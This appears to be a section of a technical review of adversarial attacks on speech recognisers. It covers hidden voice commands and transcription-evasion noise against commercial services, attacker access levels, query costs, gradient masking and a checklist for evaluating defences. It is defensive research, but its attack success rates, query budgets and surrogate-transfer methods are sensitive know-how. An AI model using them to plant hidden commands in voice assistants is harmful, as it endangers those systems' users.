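A company that keeps its recogniser's weights private denies attackers its gradients, but it still knows little about what those attackers can do. One may only be able to apply a fixed filter to a recording, while another may have downloaded the public model from which the company built its own. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that anyone claiming a defence state what they assume about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise no experiment can refute the claim.

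An attacker without the target's gradients could know nothing about the target, or could have the text it returns, its output scores, the weights of an unrelated public model, or the weights of the public model the target is built on. Most of the evidence so far comes from recognisers that researchers ran themselves. Tests on commercial services come closer to a real attack, because the researchers usually know neither a service's design nor its training data.

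### Commercial speech services

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, hid ten spoken commands in songs. They computed the noise on four small public recognisers, without querying the targets. An attack counted as successful only if the transcript matched the command exactly. All ten commands worked on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 21.9 dB. With one public recogniser instead of four, success averaged 81% and the noise was about 5 dB louder.

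A command counted as a success if at least one altered recording of it worked, so a score of ten out of ten commands does not mean that every recording works. Fang, Zhang and colleagues played ten recordings of each command aloud to Siri and Alexa, up to three times each, and an average of 6.6 recordings per command succeeded.

This attack on OpenAI's service, which ran a large version of Whisper, may have succeeded where Xie and colleagues' transfer from wav2vec 2.0 to Whisper-small failed because the two attacks start from different sounds. Fang, Zhang and colleagues started with a quiet recording of the command itself and then optimised it, so Whisper received something close to faint, genuine speech. A recogniser that is good at picking out faint speech may therefore help this attacker. The noise that succeeded averaged 13 to 14 dB on Jasper and QuartzNet, two convolutional models, 18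 dB on Whisper base and 24 dB on Whisper large, where higher figures mean quieter noise. Quieter noise therefore worked on the more accurate models, which is the opposite of the trend for gradient-free attacks that only try to cause errors.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (*ALIF*, 2024) used queries that returned only text. They altered a command inside a speech synthesiser, aiming for sounds that a recogniser could understand but people could not. With their best settings, 46 of 48 attempts succeeded (12 phrases on each of four services, from Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek and Tencent), and each recording took about 35 queries. With only one query, used to check the finished recording, about a third of attempts succeeded.

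They made ten recordings of each phrase and kept the best, so the attack may need closer to 350 queries per phrase in total. They cite a price of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's service, or 0.4 cents each, so 350 queries would cost $1.40. Occam, an earlier attack that also used only text, needed about 30,000 queries in Fang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, which would cost $120 at the same rate.

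Causing errors in ordinary speech required no queries. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a tool for speakers who want to avoid automatic transcription. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses audio into a code and then rebuilds the audio from that code. The tool adds the same pattern to every code before rebuilding the audio. They computed the pattern with gradients from Deep Speech 2.

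| Service | Clean WER | WER with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.1% | 90.1% |
| Amazon | 2.6% | 82.5% |
| iFlytek | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| Alibaba | 3.0% | 87.7% |

The WER on Whisper-large-v3 was 97%, although the surrogate was a much older and very different model. The changes to the audio were obvious, however, and 49 listeners rated the quality of the altered speech 2.9 out of 5 on average. An older universal pattern, added directly to the waveform, produced WERs of 43% to 109% on the four services, but the resulting speech was rated only 1.6.

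The results also depend on the target phrase that Jin and colleagues steered the pattern towards in training. The figures above come from "open the door". On iFlytek, the pattern steered towards that phrase garbled at least half of the characters in 80% of recordings. The average over ten different phrases was 71%.

In *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2025) mixed two spoken commands and altered the mixture so that a recogniser would transcribe only one. Using a single public surrogate model, they obtained exactly the chosen transcript from 52% of the altered recordings on Whisper and 48% on Microsoft's service. This goal is easier than inserting new words, because the chosen command is already audible. They did not report how often the two services ignore one of the voices without an attack.

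All these figures apply to the services as they were when tested. Cheng and colleagues note that recordings made for Devil's Whisper, an earlier attack that used confidence scores, stopped working on later versions of the target.

### Five kinds of access

The table gives the strongest relevant results for each kind of access. "No SNR" marks methods that rebuild or synthesise the speech.

| What the attacker has | What researchers have achieved | Noise | Queries to the target | Where evidence is missing |
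|---|---|---|---|---|
| No queries and no surrogate | Kenansville: WER of 41% to 50% on two newer English models | 10 dB | None | Current commercial services and large versions of Whisper |
| Queries that return text | 96% of exact phrases on four services (Cheng and colleagues); GATAS: 98% of transcripts changed on Whisper tiny | No SNR | About 35 per recording; about 5,000 per sentence | Quiet added noise on large models |
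| Queries that return scores | Genetic search: 7 to 20 points added to WER on seven models (Olivier and Raj) | 20 dB | 2,000 rounds, with many queries in each | Whisper, and better search methods on any newer model |
| An unrelated public model | All ten exact commands on four services (Fang, Zhang and colleagues); WER of 83% to 90% on four services (Jin and colleagues) | 21.9 dB; no SNR | None | Which surrogates work on which targets |
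| The public model behind the target | Average WER raised from 16.4% to 92.6% (Nafez and colleagues) | At least 27 dB | None | Exact commands on private versions of Whisper |

The row for attackers who see output scores contains weaker results than the row for those who see only text, even though scores give an attacker more information. This difference reflects which experiments researchers chose to run. An attacker who receives scores can ignore them and use a text-only attack, so a defender should assume an attacker can match the best result in any row whose requirements they meet.

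The most serious case is a target fine-tuned from a public base model, because an attacker can use the base model to craft quiet noise that does severe damage, without contacting the target. A company that fine-tuned Whisper or wav2vec 2.0 should therefore assume that attackers can do nearly as much harm as they could with the fine-tuned weights, unless it has tested a defence against this attack.

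### What the attacker wants

The same result can be a success for one attacker and useless to another.

| Attacker | Transcript needed | Noise they can tolerate | Can they tailor the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker avoiding transcription | Wrong in the words that matter | As much as the listener will accept | Yes, but a live call leaves little time |
| Person issuing a hidden command | Exactly the command | Little, if anyone nearby might understand it | Yes, hours or days in advance |
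| Radio jammer | Wrong in the words that matter | A lot, on a channel with static | No, one pattern must suit every message |

For a speaker avoiding transcription, WER is only a rough guide because it doesn't measure which words are wrong. A 20% WER may be enough if the errors fall on names and places, but even 80% may be too little if one keyword survives. Success criteria can also be misleading. Jin and colleagues required at least half of the characters to be wrong and excluded recordings for which the service returned nothing, though an empty transcript would be ideal for this speaker. Loud methods such as Kenansville at 10 dB remain relevant because the speech only has to stay intelligible to the person on the other end of the call.

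A hidden command fails if one word is wrong, but the attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.4$, at least one of three succeeds 78% of the time. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, reached the 40% rate by playing a recording through a speaker to wav2vec 2.0. He had full access to the model's gradients, yet the recording took 11.5 hours to compute and listeners heard the alteration as noise.

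Distance also gives some protection. In one bedroom test by Cheng and colleagues, an Amazon Echo obeyed six of seven commands from 15 centimetres away, three from half a metre and one from two metres. How well the commands stay hidden also depends on the playback equipment. The 38 people who listened to songs altered by Fang, Zhang and colleagues recognised under 4% of the commands through a laptop speaker, even on a second hearing, and 23% through headphones.

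A radio jammer could use the patterns that Reif and colleagues evolved, but they did serious damage to wav2vec 2.0 only at about 5 dB or louder. Jin and colleagues' pattern also works on any recording and sounds better, but a jammer can't use it in the same way, because it requires passing the speaker's own voice through an autoencoder and a jammer can only add sound to somebody else's transmission.

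### What hidden weights and query limits are worth

Keeping weights private does make attacks harder. When Fang, Zhang and colleagues tried Carlini and Wagner's attack on the commercial services without access to the services' gradients, none of the ten commands worked. TransferBreaker, the defence for fine-tuned models, also protects far better against an attacker who has only the public model than against one who has the private weights.

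Query limits can stop or delay a search. At 1,000 queries a day, a 30,000-query attack takes a month, and the company may update its model before the attack finishes. Fang, Zhang and colleagues add that large numbers of very similar queries are easy to detect. But a 350-query attack would still fit within a day, and the limit doesn't affect attackers who compute everything on a surrogate model.

Secrecy therefore makes attacks harder, but it is a poor basis for a defence. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a system should remain safe even if the attacker knows how it works. They allow a defender to keep some information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't extract it through queries.

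A company that fine-tuned a public model can replace its private weights by fine-tuning that model again, but noise computed on the public model will probably work on the new version too. Which public model the company started from is a more important secret. The company can't change this without rebuilding its recogniser, and an attacker may be able to identify the public model from the recogniser's characteristic mistakes.

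Fresh randomness for each recording meets both conditions better. Pizarro and colleagues chose among three numerical precisions at random each time the recogniser ran. An attacker who knows about this defence can optimise the noise for all three precisions at once. Pizarro and colleagues report that such attackers had to use highly perceptible noise when the defence was combined with a detector that checks the recogniser's output for signs of uncertainty. This would considerably hinder an attacker trying to hide a command, but would matter less to a speaker who doesn't mind sounding distorted.

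### Gradient masking

Gradient-free attacks can also test whether a defence is genuine. A defence can make a model's gradients useless without removing the harmful perturbations, which researchers call gradient masking. PGD then fails and the model looks secure, but an attacker who finds the same perturbations another way can still use them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which a defence can cause it:

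- The defence includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, so the gradient is missing or wrong.
- The defence changes the input or the network at random, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.
- The defence makes the computation so deep that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading 2018 conference. Seven depended on masking gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partially. They replaced steps that had no gradient with smooth approximations, averaged gradients over the random choices, and rewrote deep computations in a more manageable form.

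Some warning signs of gradient masking have appeared in speech recognition. A single large step should not do more damage than many small ones, but it did on the Espresso transformer until Żelasko and colleagues removed label smoothing. Damage should grow with the noise limit, but in Armory's tests PGD did no more harm to Deep Speech 2 at 20 dB than at 30 dB, where less noise is allowed. Neither model had a special defence, so masking can arise by accident. An attack can also fail because its settings are poor.

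Another warning sign is a gradient-free attack that does more damage than one that uses gradients. An attacker with full access can use any perturbation that a gradient-free attacker finds, so full access should never be a disadvantage. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), masking does not affect black-box attacks, because they don't use gradients. Olivier and Raj gave this as one reason to include the genetic attack in their tests.

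If a gradient-free attack does more damage than a gradient attack, the gradient attack has missed something. If it does less, the gradients may be sound, or the gradient-free attack may be weak. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints* (2020), which tests an image classifier, ignores the possibility of a weak attack. It reports that black-box attacks did less damage than white-box ones and concludes that the defence "thus does not obfuscate gradients", although it also checks that iterative attacks beat single-step ones.

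Bayes' rule shows what such a result is worth. Let $W$ be the observation that the gradient-free attack did little damage:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{masked}\mid W)}{\Pr(\text{genuine}\mid W)}=\frac{\Pr(W\mid\text{masked})}{\Pr(W\mid\text{genuine})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{masked})}{\Pr(\text{genuine})}$$

Suppose a strong gradient-free attack does little damage to 95% of genuine defences but only 10% of masked ones. If it does little damage to a new defence, the odds of masking fall by a factor of 9.5. If the attack were weak and did little damage to 90% of masked defences as well, the same result would lower the odds by only about 5%, which is almost no evidence against masking.

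Genetic search on newer recognisers is close to the weak case. It gave the undefended large wav2vec model a WER of only 11% at 20 dB, while the Carlini-Wagner attack controlled every word with much quieter noise. If a defence only spoiled that model's gradients, the WER under PGD might fall from, say, 90% to 15%, while the WER under the genetic attack stayed at 11%. The gradient attack would still do more damage, so the defence would pass the test without making the model any safer.

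The test is informative only if the gradient-free attack succeeds against the undefended model. If no such attack is available for a recogniser, noise computed on an undefended copy is a better check. The defence has not altered the gradients used to compute this noise, and the noise usually transfers well between models that share weights. If it does more damage than an attack that uses the defended model's own gradients, the defence is probably masking those gradients.

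### A minimum evaluation

A security claim concerns the worst perturbation within some limit, but every attack finds only one candidate for the worst. If $\delta_k$ is the noise that attack $k$ found for a recording, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{WER}(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\max_k\,\mathrm{WER}(x+\delta_k)$$

where every $\delta_k$ is within the limit $\epsilon$. The measured damage is a lower bound on the possible damage, and adding a weak attack to the list barely raises it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that much of the reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory for this reason. The mistakes in earlier speech experiments suggest six measurements that any claim of robustness should include.

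1. **Clean WER beside attacked WER.** Both figures should come from the same recordings and the same scoring program. The clean figure also shows whether a defence has harmed ordinary transcription.

2. **Random noise at the same SNR.** Olivier and Raj's test of the genetic attack lacked this control. It can't establish security by itself, however. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find it.

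3. **WER against SNR.** The curve should run from noise that people can't hear to noise so loud that the recogniser fails. At a single quiet setting, Kenansville would have made even Deep Speech 2 look robust. A curve that levels off well before complete failure suggests that the attack has a problem.

4. **WER against the number of queries.** A search that is still gaining when it stops has not shown its limit. One that has levelled off may have a flaw that more queries won't fix. The evaluation should also state whether each query returned text or scores, and count every failed attempt in the total.

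5. **A white-box attack designed for the defence.** Robustness to an attacker with full access implies robustness to attackers with less, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but the reverse does not hold. They warn that standard attacks with default settings are not enough. Whisper illustrates this, since Olivier and Raj had to change the Carlini-Wagner objective before it worked reliably.

6. **Transfer from the closest public model.** For a fine-tuned recogniser, this is the model the company started from. If the defence involves special training, the evaluation should also use a surrogate with the same training, because TransferBreaker protected much less well against attackers who copied it.

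A company can make all six measurements on its own recogniser because it has the weights, even if its attackers do not. An outside researcher testing a commercial service cannot run the white-box attack and usually doesn't know which public model is most similar to the service's. If that researcher's attacks fail, the service may still be vulnerable to an attacker with a better surrogate.
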